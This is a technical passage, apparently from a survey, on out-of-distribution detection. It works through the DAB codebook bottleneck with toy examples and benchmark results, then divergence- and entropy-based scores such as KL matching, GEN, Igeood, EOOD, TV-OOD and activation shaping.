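The first term measures how far the encoding's center is from the code's, and the other terms compare the widths of the two distributions. If the code is N(0, 1), the KL divergence is zero for the encoding N(0, 1), 0.81 nats for N(0, 4) and 1.81 nats for N(0, 0.01). All three encodings have the same center as the code, so a distance between centers would not distinguish them. An input can therefore look unfamiliar because its encoding is unusually vague or unusually precise.

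### The best single code

With one code for the whole training set, the average distortion is lowest when the code is the average of the encodings. This follows from a property of Bregman divergences, which include KL divergence. Each of them comes from a convex function F:

B(a, c) = F(a) − F(c) − F′(c)(a − c).

This is the height of F at a above the tangent drawn at c. With F(x) = x², for example, it equals (a − c)². For any points aᵢ with mean ā,

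average of B(aᵢ, c) = average of B(aᵢ, ā) + B(ā, c).

The slope term depends on the points only through their mean, so moving c away from ā adds exactly B(ā, c) to the average. That amount is never negative, so the mean is the best center for any F. Banerjee and colleagues used this fact to extend k-means beyond squared distance.

For KL divergence, the mean is the average encoder, which is the distribution you get by picking a random training input and sampling from its encoding. In the earlier example of the clerk who labels pictures, it is the 70/30 mix of notes. It is also the true marginal p(z), which is why VIB's bound is tightest when the learned marginal matches it.

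The average encoder has one component for every training input, so storing it exactly would save nothing. DAB instead restricts each code to a Gaussian. The best Gaussian has the same means of z and z² as the average encoder. Suppose half the training inputs are cats, each encoded as N(0, 0.25), and half are dogs, each encoded as N(4, 0.25). The means of z and z² are 2 and 8.25, so the variance is 8.25 − 2² = 4.25 and the best code is N(2, 4.25).

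This code uses 1.42 nats per training input, compared with 0.69 for the exact two-part mixture. The extra 0.72 nats come from using one Gaussian for two separate groups. Most of the wasted probability lies between the groups, so an unfamiliar input that lands there can look normal.

The direction of the divergence also matters. *Bregman sided and symmetrized centroids* notes that the center is always the plain mean when it is the second argument, but depends on the divergence when it is the first. If the example used KL(code‖encoding), the best single code would be N(2, 0.25), which lies between the two groups and is too narrow to cover either. An unfamiliar input with that encoding would score 0, while every cat and dog would score 8.

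### The loss and the four updates

Several codes can cover separate groups without covering the gap. Let D_κ(x) be the divergence of x's encoding from code κ, s_κ(x) the share of x assigned to that code, and π_κ the code's overall popularity. The full objective is to minimize the average over training inputs of

−log q(y|z) + β [ Σ s_κ(x) D_κ(x) + T Σ s_κ(x) ln(s_κ(x)/π_κ) ],

where z is a sample from the encoding and q(y|z) is the probability that the decoder gives the correct label. The first sum in the brackets is the expected distortion and the second is the rate. The weight β sets how strongly the codebook shapes the encodings, and the temperature T sets the price of the rate.

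Training alternates between four updates:

1. Adjust the encoder and decoder by gradient descent, with the codebook and the shares fixed. The rate term doesn't depend on the network at this step, so only the classification loss and the expected distortion matter.
2. Recalculate the shares: s_κ(x) = π_κ exp(−D_κ(x)/T) / Σ_j π_j exp(−D_j(x)/T).
3. Set each popularity π_κ to the average share that code κ receives.
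4. Move each code toward the centroid of the encodings assigned to it.

The centroid in the last update has a closed form. Its mean m is the average of the encoder means μ(x), weighted by the shares. Its covariance is the average of Σ(x) + (μ(x) − m)(μ(x) − m)ᵀ, with the same weights. A code is therefore wide if its encodings are wide or if their means lie far apart.

The last three updates are the clustering algorithm of Banerjee and colleagues, applied to distributions instead of points. DAB differs from fitting clusters to a finished network because the first update changes the encodings while the algorithm clusters them. The network learns to produce encodings that a small codebook can represent.

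With k = 1, every share is 1 and the rate is zero, which leaves

−log q(y|z) + β KL(p(z|x)‖q₁).

This is VIB with a learned Gaussian marginal.

Using more codes changes what the penalty discourages. In the example of cats and dogs, keeping the groups apart with a single code gives a distortion of 1.42 nats per input, so a large β moves them closer together and makes them harder to classify. With two codes, N(0, 0.25) and N(4, 0.25), the groups can stay apart with zero distortion. The choice of code then stores the label, and the penalty applies only to differences within a group.

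The conditional entropy bottleneck had a similar aim, but it used labels to give each class its own distribution. DAB assigns inputs to groups without using labels, so it can score a new input whose label is unknown. The groups may not match the classes. For example, one code may cover two similar classes, or two codes may split a varied class.

### Scoring a new input

The score of a new input is its expected distortion,

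S(x) = Σ s_κ(x) KL(p(z|x)‖q_κ).

KL divergence between Gaussians has a formula, so the score needs no sampling and takes one pass through the network.

Suppose the codes for cats and dogs are N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), equally popular, and the temperature is 1. They are wider than the encodings, as they might be early in training. For an encoding with mean 0 and variance 0.25, the divergences from the two codes are 0.32 and 8.32. The second code gets a share of only about 0.0003, so the score is 0.32. An encoding halfway between the groups is 2.32 from each code and scores 2.32 however the shares fall. The table compares these scores with those from the best single code:

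| Mean of the encoding | Two codes | One code, N(2, 4.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, a training input | 0.32 | 1.42 |
| 2, in the gap | 2.32 | 0.95 |
| 8, beyond the dogs | 8.32 | 5.18 |

The single code ranks the gap as more familiar than the training data. It still detects the input at 8, so a test with only distant inputs would not reveal this failure.

The fourth update would widen the difference further. If it moved each code all the way to its centroid, the code for cats would become N(0.001, 0.255). The training inputs would then score almost zero, and the gap would score about 7.8.

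### Rare groups and unused codes

The score leaves out the rate, so it depends little on how common an input's group is. If dogs make up 1% of the training data instead of half, the popularities are 0.99 and 0.01. A dog encoded at 4 then has a rate of 4.32 nats, but its score is only 0.58. A detector that added the rate to the score would flag many ordinary dogs. Leaving out the rate makes sense if the goal is to find new classes, since a rare class is still known.

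The popularities still affect the score through the shares, which can protect against the problem with unused codes described in the previous section. Suppose the codebook contains a third code, N(8, 1), with a popularity of one in a million. A detector that measures distance to the nearest code would give an input at 8 a score of 0.32. DAB assigns only 0.6% of the input to the unused code and gives the input a score of 8.27.

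The protection covers only codes that training inputs rarely use. DAB's loss measures distortion only on training inputs and doesn't require other inputs to be far from the codes. Like point-based detectors, DAB depends on the encoder to avoid feature collapse.

### Temperature, regularization and dimension

Apostolopoulou and colleagues ran ablations on the number of codes, the temperature, the regularization weight β and the dimension of the representation. Judging by the formulas, each of these should matter.

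At a low temperature, an input belongs almost entirely to one code. At a high temperature, the shares approach the overall popularities, so each input is compared with codes made for other groups. With the codes N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), the scores change as follows:

| Mean of the encoding | T = 1 | T = 4 | T = 10 | Very high T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, a training input | 0.32 | 1.27 | 2.80 | 4.32 |
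| 2, in the gap | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 8, beyond the dogs | 8.32 | 8.38 | 10.31 | 20.32 |

Above a temperature of about 7.3, the gap again scores as more in-distribution than the training data. A codebook of several Gaussians can therefore fail in the same way as a single Gaussian if the assignments are too soft.

The regularization weight β can be set too low or too high. If β is zero, the loss does not keep the encodings close to the codebook, and the encodings of a class can spread until no small set of Gaussians describes them well. When β is very large, the loss is lowest when the encoder places every input exactly on a code. Familiar inputs then have tiny scores, but the encoder also discards most differences between inputs, possibly including those that would reveal an unfamiliar one.

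A larger representation can hold more evidence, but it also adds noise to the score. Suppose each code has variance 1 in every coordinate, and the means of the encodings around it have variance 0.75. For familiar inputs, each coordinate's contribution to the score then has a standard deviation of about 0.53 nats. An unfamiliar input that is 3 units from the code's mean in one coordinate adds 4.5 nats there. If the coordinates are independent, this is 3 standard deviations of the total score for familiar inputs with 8 coordinates, but less than 0.4 with 512. A smaller representation makes the deviation easier to detect, provided the encoder kept that coordinate.

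The codebook is small. It stores 450 values for ten Gaussians over eight dimensions, including their full covariances and popularities. The Mahalanobis detector in the previous section needed about 140,000 for CIFAR-10. Most of this difference comes from the smaller representation, since ten full covariance matrices over 512 features would need over a million values.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained DAB on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN house numbers (far OOD) and CIFAR-100 (near OOD). They compared it with ensembles of five networks, which detect unfamiliar inputs partly by how much their members disagree. The table also includes SVHN results for two simpler versions of the bottleneck. All figures are AUROC.

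| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| DAB | 0.986 | 0.922 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.970 | 0.916 |
| DAB with one code | 0.906 | – |
| VIB with a mixture of ten Gaussians | 0.715 | – |

On SVHN, DAB ranked 1.4% of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images in the wrong order, less than half of the ensemble's 3.0%. On CIFAR-100 the difference was small, with 7.8% for DAB and 8.4% for the ensemble. The CIFAR-100 result matters more for the claim that DAB detects better than ensembles, because SVHN's house numbers are a fairly easy test.

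DAB's practical advantage over ensembles is larger than its lead in AUROC, because it needs only one network and an ensemble must train and run five. Even equal detection would therefore be a good result. But the ensembles classified CIFAR-10 more accurately than DAB did, which AUROC for OOD detection doesn't measure. A user who can run five networks may still prefer an ensemble, because most inputs in ordinary use are familiar and must be labelled correctly.

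How much accuracy is worth giving up for better OOD detection depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a single network's error rate on familiar inputs is 0.5 percentage points higher than an ensemble's, but the rate at which it accepts unfamiliar inputs is 10 percentage points lower. In 10,000 inputs of which 1% are unfamiliar, the single network makes about 50 more labeling mistakes and avoids 10 false acceptances. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the two effects balance when about 4.8% of inputs are unfamiliar. In a medical setting, accepting an unfamiliar scan might be far worse than one more labeling mistake, which would favor the single network.

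### Why ten components did worse than one

VIB with a mixture of ten Gaussians as its marginal scored 0.715 on SVHN, while DAB with a single Gaussian, which has the same form as VIB, scored 0.906. The mixture can represent any single Gaussian by making its ten components identical, so the gap must come from something in the training or the scoring rather than from limited flexibility.

The two methods use their Gaussians differently. A mixture sums the components into one distribution and measures the divergence from that sum:

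VIB with a mixture: KL(p(z|x) ‖ Σ π_κ q_κ).

DAB measures the divergence from each code separately and then averages the results. At a temperature of 1, the divergence from a mixture of the same codes is never greater than DAB's distortion plus its rate.

The mixture's more lenient score still works in the example of cats and dogs. With components N(0, 0.25) and N(4, 0.25), the mixture gives training inputs a score of 0.69 nats and inputs in the gap about 5.4. With the same codes, DAB gives training inputs 0 and inputs in the gap 8. Both scores rank the gap as unfamiliar, unlike the single Gaussian. The definition of a mixture marginal does not explain an AUROC as low as 0.715.

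The divergence from a mixture is harder to calculate because it has no closed form, so training has to estimate it from samples. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) identifies this sampling as the drawback of using a mixture in a related bottleneck method. In the example, the true divergence for the encoding in the gap is 5.4 nats. An estimate from a single sample has a standard deviation of about 2.4 nats, and averaging 30 samples reduces that to about 0.4. This noise could affect training more than the final scores, because training updates often use few samples.

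There is also evidence that a mixture can work in practice. Alemi and colleagues trained a VIB classifier on FashionMNIST with a mixture of 200 Gaussians as the marginal, and it detected handwritten digits well. They found that a few dozen samples gave predictions with surprisingly low variance. This result makes it unlikely that mixture marginals fail in general, but it doesn't show that the same approach would work on CIFAR-10, because the network encoded small grayscale images in only three numbers.

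Poor optimization seems the most plausible explanation. The ten components probably differed from one another. If they had started out identical, they would have received identical updates and behaved like one Gaussian, which should score nearer 0.906 than 0.715. Some components may have become broad enough to cover the region where house numbers land, or the encoder and the mixture may have settled into a poor arrangement together. The 0.715 would then describe one trained mixture, and a better-tuned one might do much better.

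Apostolopoulou and colleagues trained the codebook with a learning rate of 0.001 when it had one code and 0.1 when it had several. The increase from 0.906 to 0.986 therefore reflects a hundredfold change in learning rate as well as the additional codes. They may have needed the smaller rate to train a single code well, in which case the comparison is fair to the single code. Running each codebook size at several learning rates would separate the two effects.

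A bottleneck term can also help for reasons unrelated to compression. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* makes this point about VIB with a fixed standard Gaussian marginal, citing work by Tschannen and colleagues. The mismatch between the fixed marginal and the true one acts as extra regularization, which can dominate performance. DAB learns its codes, so the mismatch should be smaller, but the codes are still Gaussian and the encoder still adapts to them. One could test how much the codebook contributes by scoring the same DAB encodings with an ordinary nearest-neighbor distance. If that detected SVHN equally well, DAB's performance would come mostly from how training shaped the encodings.

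### Predicting mistakes

Apostolopoulou and colleagues also used DAB's score to predict which familiar inputs the classifier would mislabel, and they report better results than earlier methods, including ensembles. This is more surprising than good OOD detection, because VIB's rate was worse than its predictive entropy at finding mistakes in the FashionMNIST study.

Using several codes can make the score sensitive to ambiguity. If the codes line up with the classes, an input that could be a cat or a dog tends to land between two codes and get a high score. With a single code covering all classes, the same input may be near the center and get a low score. In the toy example, the gap scores 2.32 with several codes and 0.95 with a single code.

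The same example shows that the score doesn't distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. An encoding with mean −2 lies on the far side of the cats from the dogs and probably comes from an image of an unusual cat or something else, but its score is also 2.32. A user who wants to send ambiguous images to a person and discard unfamiliar ones would still need the predicted label probabilities. These separate the two cases if the decoder's predictions are uncertain in the gap and confident at −2.

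Comparing misclassification AUROC between networks can also be misleading, because each network's AUROC is computed on its own mistakes. Suppose one network mislabels 5 images in 100. Three of these mistakes are obvious and score above every correctly labeled image, while the score is no better than guessing on the other two. The AUROC is (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 0.8. If an ensemble corrects the three obvious mistakes, only the two difficult ones are left and its AUROC is 0.5. The ensemble looks much worse at predicting mistakes, although it makes fewer of them. The ensembles were more accurate than DAB, so their misclassification AUROCs should be compared with DAB's cautiously.

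Apostolopoulou and colleagues also tested DAB on regression, where the network predicts a number. The codebook and the score stay the same, and only the first term of the loss changes, because the decoder now assigns a probability to the correct number instead of the correct class. The score is useful here because a regression network has no class probabilities to serve as a simple measure of confidence. If the network predicts a variance, that variance mostly describes noise in the training data and can take any value for inputs far from that data. The distance from the codebook can still grow for such inputs if the encoder moves them away from the codes.

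### ImageNet-O and its filter

On ImageNet-O, DAB had an AUROC of 0.743, compared with 0.642 for the baseline. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so this result suggests that a codebook can work beyond ten classes. But the margin is hard to interpret because of how the test set was made.

To build ImageNet-O, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, removed the images that belong to ImageNet's thousand classes from the larger ImageNet-22K collection. From the rest, they kept images that a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, assigned to one of those thousand classes with high confidence. They then selected 2,000 clear pictures by hand. ImageNet-O contains a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, for example, which resembles the triceratops in the training classes.

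This filter penalizes detectors that rely on confidence. Suppose two detectors each miss 20 of 100 unfamiliar images and their misses are independent. If a test keeps only the 20 images that the first detector missed, the first catches none and the second catches 16. The second looks far better, although the two were equally good on all 100 images.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) found this effect on a large scale in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*. They tested 525 ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-O, using the highest class probability as the score. ResNet-50 came last, while many of the others did quite well. Galil and colleagues therefore call the test set strongly biased.

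But Hendrycks and colleagues found that the filtered images also misled networks that weren't used to select them, including DenseNet-121, whose detection was close to chance. The images are probably somewhat difficult for DAB too, since an image that the network confidently mistakes for a triceratops is likely to have an encoding near those of real triceratops images. DAB's 0.743 therefore shows some success on difficult images, but we can't assume that it would have the same lead of 0.101 on unfiltered photographs, especially over a baseline that uses class probabilities.

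Some of the images are also not OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from ImageNet-O, set aside the unclear ones, and found an object from the thousand training classes in 20.2% of the rest. Some came from categories that overlap with a training class, such as pickles and cucumbers. Others happened to show a familiar object alongside the unfamiliar one.

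If a perfect detector ranked these images like ordinary familiar ones, its AUROC would be 0.798 × 1 + 0.202 × 0.5 = 0.899. Under the same assumption, DAB's AUROC on the truly unfamiliar images would be about 0.80, and the baseline's about 0.68. The correction slightly increases DAB's lead, but it may not apply equally to both methods. The familiar objects passed the confidence filter, so a score based on confidence might rank these images as more familiar than ordinary images from the training classes.

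Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to avoid these problems. It has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, and they checked each one for familiar objects. Many detectors had trouble consistently beating the highest class probability on it. Many detectors that did well on natural photographs also failed on the additional set of synthetic images, which imitate problems such as camera failures. Testing DAB on both sets would show whether its lead on ImageNet-O depends on the filter.

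Galil and colleagues offer another way to make the comparison fair. They measure how confident a model is on each unfamiliar class, sort the classes by that confidence, and form tests at 11 levels of difficulty. They use 150 images per class to measure difficulty and 50 others for testing. They select hard cases separately for each model and score, so none is tested on images chosen because they were hard for another.

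### Use since 2024

There is little sign of follow-up work on DAB. No independent replication of its results appears to have been published by late 2026, so the 2024 figures are still the main evidence for it. In their July 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg discuss DUQ, DDU and the Gaussian-process method DUE as ways to estimate uncertainty with a single network, but they don't include DAB among them. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists no later paper by Apostolopoulou.

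## Divergences and entropies as scores

DAB scores an input by the KL divergence of its encoding from a codebook. A detector can also use the divergence between the classifier's class probabilities for an input and a stored template. Researchers also use divergences in training to separate the features of ID and OOD inputs. These divergences compare whole populations of inputs, so training requires either OOD examples or assumptions about what they look like.

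### How the choice of divergence changes the ranking

Suppose a three-class network usually gives cats the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and a detector stores this as the template for cats. The table compares two new outputs with the template, using KL divergence in both directions (in nats) and total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities.

| Output | KL(output‖template) | KL(template‖output) | Total variation |
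|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.07 | infinite | 0.05 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The first output is close to the template and the second is far from it by two of the measures. KL(template‖output) reverses the order because it is the average extra code length needed to encode labels drawn from the template with a code designed for the output, and the first output's code has no codeword for the third label.

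Networks rarely output an exact zero, but tiny probabilities cause the same problem. If the first output gives the third class a probability of one in a million, KL(template‖output) is 0.51, slightly below the second output's 0.55. With one in ten million it is 0.62, and the order reverses. The ranking depends on a probability that nobody would trust to that precision. Total variation barely changes with such differences, but for the same reason it barely distinguishes a very unlikely class from an impossible one.

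### Matching outputs to templates

A classifier with a thousand classes often divides its probability among similar ones, so its highest probability can be low for a perfectly ordinary image. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed KL matching to allow for this. For each class k, they average the outputs for all validation images that the network assigns to that class, which gives a template d_k. The score of a new input is

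S(x) = min over k of KL(p(y|x) ‖ d_k).

Suppose the network regularly confuses two breeds of dog, and the template for one of them is (0.50, 0.45, 0.05). An image with exactly this output scores 0, although its highest probability is only 0.50. An image with the output (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) has the same highest probability but scores 0.68, because the network doesn't usually confuse that breed with the third class.

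The templates form a codebook for the network's outputs, and the average is the best choice for each template for the same reason as in DAB. KL matching needs no OOD data and no labels for the validation images. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce unusual patterns of confusion, so it accepts an airplane image as in-distribution if the network's output is typical for a cat.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared it with the highest probability and with MaxLogit, which uses the largest class output before normalization into probabilities. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

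| OOD images | Highest probability | MaxLogit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Two-valued noise | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Synthetic blobs | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Textures | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Places365 scenes | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

KL matching averages 0.887 and MaxLogit 0.872, but without the blobs, MaxLogit leads by about two points. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred MaxLogit because it needs no validation data.

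KL matching's advantage over the highest probability seems to require many classes. In later tests in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, KL matching had an average AUROC of 0.832 on ImageNet, against 0.816 for the highest probability, but 0.815 against 0.898 on CIFAR-10, where the classes overlap less. Many classes also make KL matching slower, because it compares each input with every template and each comparison covers every class. The amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the number of classes, as *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) points out. *MOS* (2021), a detector that divides the classes into groups, was six times as fast as KL matching and had a lower FPR95.

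### Entropy of the output

The entropy of the output measures how widely the classifier spreads its probability, and it needs no template. Generalized entropy (GEN), which Liu, Lochman and Zach introduced in 2023, gives small probabilities more weight. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the formula as

GEN(x) = Σ p^γ (1 − p)^γ, summed over the M largest probabilities p,

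with γ between 0 and 1. A higher value means a more unfamiliar input.

Suppose two outputs over ten classes both have a highest probability of 0.9, but one gives the remaining 0.1 to a single class and the other spreads it evenly over nine. The highest probability can't distinguish them, but entropy is 0.33 nats for the first and 0.54 for the second, and GEN with γ = 0.1 is 1.6 for the first and 6.5 for the second. With such a small γ, GEN depends mostly on how many classes get any appreciable probability.

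This is also why GEN keeps only the M largest probabilities. With γ = 0.1, 900 classes with a probability of one in a million each would add 226 to the sum, although together they have a probability of less than 0.001. GEN needs no OOD data in training, but the user has to choose M and γ, and the obvious way to compare settings would be to test them on OOD examples.

Scoring with the whole output distribution instead of only its highest probability may improve detection little. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) compared entropy with the highest probability on networks trained on CIFAR-10. With the standard training loss, AUROC on SVHN was 0.884 for entropy and 0.882 for the highest probability. Training with the proposed loss raised the entropy result to 0.949. Results for the standard networks varied widely between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.034, because some networks labeled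 SVHN's house numbers with high confidence. No function of the output can correct this if those confident outputs look the same as the outputs for familiar images. Entropy also combines uncertainty about an ambiguous label with uncertainty about the model, which Bayesian methods try to separate.

### Distance along the space of distributions

Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *Igeood*, replaced KL divergence with the Fisher–Rao distance, the length of the shortest path between two distributions within their family. Lengths along the path depend on how easily samples can distinguish neighboring distributions. For two lists of class probabilities p and q, the distance is

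d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σ √(p_y q_y)).

It is the same in both directions and never exceeds π, so it stays finite even when a probability is zero. For the cat template, it is 0.49 for the first output and 1.13 for the second.

Igeood finds a centroid for each class by minimizing the average distance to that class's training outputs. One might expect the score to be the distance to the nearest centroid, but Gomes and colleagues found that the sum of the distances to all centroids worked slightly better. A low sum means an unfamiliar input. This sounds backward until one works out some cases. With ten classes and centroids that are certain of their own class, the values are:

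| Output | Distance to nearest centroid | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of one class | 0 | 28.3 |
| Even split between two | 1.57 | 28.3 |
| Even split between three | 1.91 | 27.7 |
| Even split among ten | 2.50 | 25.0 |

A confident output is close to one centroid and as far as possible from the other nine, so its sum is high. An output split between two classes has the same sum, because the distance it gains from one centroid it loses from the other. Spreading the output over more classes lowers the sum. Real centroids are less extreme, so the sums for a confident output and a two-class split would not be exactly equal.

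Igeood doesn't retrain the network, but Gomes and colleagues tuned its temperature, which controls how evenly the outputs spread, on an OOD dataset. Igeood uses a more elaborate distance but scored only slightly higher than simpler methods. Averaged over six combinations of network and training set, AUROC was 0.857 for Igeood, 0.852 for the energy score, which combines all the class outputs before normalization, and 0.848 for the highest probability.

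A second version of Igeood models hidden features as Gaussians with a diagonal covariance. The Fisher–Rao distance can compare the standard deviations of Gaussians as well as their means, but a single input has no standard deviation. Without OOD data, Igeood assigns it the standard deviation of the training features. The distance for a feature that is t standard deviations from the class mean is then 2√2 arcsinh(t/(2√2)), which ranks inputs on that feature exactly as t does.

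The difference appears when many features are combined, because the function grows slowly for large t. One feature at 10 standard deviations adds 100 to a squared Mahalanobis distance, while 36 features at one standard deviation add 36 in total. The same deviations add 31 and 35 to a squared Fisher–Rao distance, so the many small deviations count slightly more than the single large one.

Gomes and colleagues compared this version with a Mahalanobis detector that also combined several layers. When tuned on adversarial images (training images altered to fool the classifier), Igeood reduced average FPR95 from 23.0% to 20.5% but had the higher AUROC in only three of six cases. When given 1,000 images from each OOD test source, from which it could also estimate the means and widths of OOD features, Igeood reduced FPR95 from 18.9% to 7.1%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on having samples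 from the OOD sources it is tested on.

### Entropy between the blocks of a network

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *EOOD*, looked for evidence before the output. A deep network passes an image through a sequence of blocks, each of which turns one set of feature maps into another. EOOD scores an image by the conditional entropy of a block's input given its output,

H(input | output) = H(input and output together) − H(output),

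and flags images with a low value. Across many images, this would measure the information that the block discards. For a single image, though, a deterministic network has only one input and one output at each block, so there is no uncertainty to measure. EOOD instead treats the channels of the feature maps as if they were samples and estimates entropy from the distances between them. The score describes how varied the channels are within one image. It also depends on scale, since doubling every activation that enters the block adds ln 2 nats per dimension.

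EOOD chooses the block by cutting training images into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. For each block, it computes the absolute difference in conditional entropy between each image and its shuffled copy, then divides the average difference by the largest. It selects the block with the highest ratio. This requires no real OOD data or retraining, but it assumes that the block most sensitive to shuffling is also sensitive to other changes.

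The ratio is an odd measure of separation because it ignores whether shuffling raises or lowers the entropy. Suppose shuffling raises the entropy by 2 for half of the images and lowers it by 2 for the rest. The ratio is then 1, its maximum, even though there may be no threshold that separates the shuffled images from the originals. If shuffling instead raises the entropy of four images by 1, 2, 3 and 4, the ratio is only 0.63. Still, in the two networks for which Yang and colleagues compared all blocks, the ratio picked the best block, which was not the last one in either network.

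With WideResNet-28, EOOD's average FPR95 was 21.8% on CIFAR-10 and 45.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 28.1% and 58.9% for the best of six other methods. Its performance varied widely between networks. On LSUN scenes, FPR95 was 8.0% for the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and 78.9% for a VGG-16 trained on the same images. On ImageNet, EOOD had the lowest average FPR95 with one network and the second lowest with another. A user would want to test the method on their own network before relying on it.

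### Estimating total variation

Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on Total Variation Estimation*, train a small addition to the classifier with a divergence and then use it to score single inputs. Their method, TV-OOD, starts from the formula

TV(p, q) = the maximum of E_p[T] − E_q[T] over all functions T with values between −½ and ½.

A network can play the part of T. TV-OOD gives every training input a label, which is its class if it is ID and an extra label, "other", if it is OOD. It then trains T to distinguish true pairs of input and label from pairs matched at random. The score is one input's contribution to this objective:

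S(x) = T(x, ŷ) − m Σ m_j T(x, j) − (1 − m) T(x, other),

where ŷ is the predicted class, m the assumed share of ID inputs and m_j the share of class j among them. A low score means an unfamiliar input.

Suppose the two classes, cats and dogs, are equally common, and half of all inputs are OOD. The best T is ½ for labels that the input makes more probable than usual and −½ for labels that it makes less probable. A clear cat then scores 0.75, and an animal that could equally be a cat or a dog scores only slightly lower, at 0.5. An airplane that the classifier calls a cat still scores −0.5.

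The best T also discards the strength of the evidence, so an input that is OOD with probability 80% gets the same score as one with probability 99%. Any finer ranking comes from how T was trained, and nothing determines T's value on inputs unlike both kinds of training data.

Ma and colleagues give two reasons to prefer total variation to KL divergence. First, the usual neural estimate of KL contains the logarithm of an average over all the data, so computing it on small batches introduces a bias that total variation avoids. Second, they take Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ KL/2, to mean that total variation is more sensitive. But the inequality implies only that total variation is small whenever KL is small. KL can still be large when total variation is small, as in the template example, where total variation was 0.05 and KL was infinite.

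Total variation still performed best in the experiments. With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 41.6% for total variation, 52.9% for KL and 57.6% for a plain classifier trained to separate ID from OOD. An ideal classifier of this kind would rank inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio, so the trained classifier's poor result must come from the training or from the OOD examples.

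TV-OOD needs OOD data in training, but this data can be made by cutting images into 64 pieces and rearranging them. With only these shuffled images, its results were uneven. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 46.0%, compared with 28.7% for ViM, a detector that combines features and outputs and uses no OOD data. Adding a large set of real outliers lowered TV-OOD's FPR95 to 24.9%. Its closest competitor in that setting, balanced energy training, had an FPR95 of 47.6%, but was trained with the real outliers alone. Adding the shuffled images lowered that to 32.5%, so they account for much of the apparent gap.

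### Training features to lie apart

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretical View for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that optimizing for classification can make a network overconfident and cause it to discard information relevant to OOD detection. They add OOD Entropy Regularization, a term in the training loss, to control what information the features capture, and report consistent improvements. The argument resembles the one about domain feature collapse and has the same gap, which is that the information may survive training.

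Other researchers expect compression to help. In *What Information Matters?*, Wang, Qiu and Huang (2026) study graphs, such as social networks, where a classifier labels each node from its features and links. A classifier that relies on the features alone will accept a node with familiar features and unfamiliar links. Their method, TIDE, uses two auxiliary networks to capture what the features and the links each predict alone, so that the main network mainly learns from the combination. All three networks have an information bottleneck. Wang and colleagues argue that the bottleneck makes predictions more confident on ID nodes and widens the entropy gap between ID and OOD nodes. They report improving FPR95 by up to 34% over strong baselines.

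The two positions are compatible if they concern different information. Hu and colleagues worry about evidence that isn't needed to predict the label, while TIDE discards cues that are spuriously correlated with it. A bottleneck can separate the two only if something in the objective distinguishes them, and TIDE's division between features and links helps make that distinction.

A method can also work when its bottleneck derivation is wrong. In *Deep Representation Learning with an Information-theoretic Loss*, Ando (2021) derived a loss that makes each class compact and moves different classes apart, using no OOD data. On MNIST, with each digit in turn held out as OOD, it clearly improved on features learned without labels. The error in the derivation is the claim that moving encodings apart reduces I(X; Z). With fixed noise, this increases I(X; Z), so spreading the classes isn't compression,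 though it may help detection. For two equally common inputs, I(X; Z) rises from zero when they share an encoding to one bit when their encodings are far apart.

### Reshaping activations

Feature shaping leaves the network as it is and changes its activations just before scoring. ReAct caps large activations. ASH sets small ones to zero and, in some versions, rescales the rest. The detector usually then computes the energy score,

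energy = −ln Σ exp(class output),

where large class outputs mean low energy and a familiar input.

Suppose a class output is the sum of four activations, and a higher output makes an image look more familiar. A familiar image with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 4, but an unfamiliar one with (0, 0, 0, 8) scores 8. Capping each activation at 1.5 changes the scores to 4 and 1.5, so the familiar image now scores higher. ReAct reports such spikes in real OOD activations and sets the cap empirically.

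Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi (2025), in *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked which shape would be best if one knew the distributions. Let Z be an activation, Z̃ its reshaped version, and Y a variable that records whether the input is ID or OOD. They minimize

−J + α [ I(Z; Z̃) − β I(Z̃; Y) ],

where J is the KL divergence between reshaped ID and OOD activations, summed over both directions as for the compressed sensor signals. The bracket is an information bottleneck. It penalizes information about the original activation and rewards information about whether the input is OOD.

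J alone doesn't determine a shape. Processing can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions, and any reversible function leaves it unchanged. The raw activation, its double and its cube all reach the maximum. With noise, the maximum may not exist. Suppose ID activations follow N(0, 1), OOD activations follow N(1, 1), and the reshaped activation is W times the original plus noise of variance 1. Then J = W²/(1 + W²) and I(Z; Z̃) = ½ ln(1 + W²):

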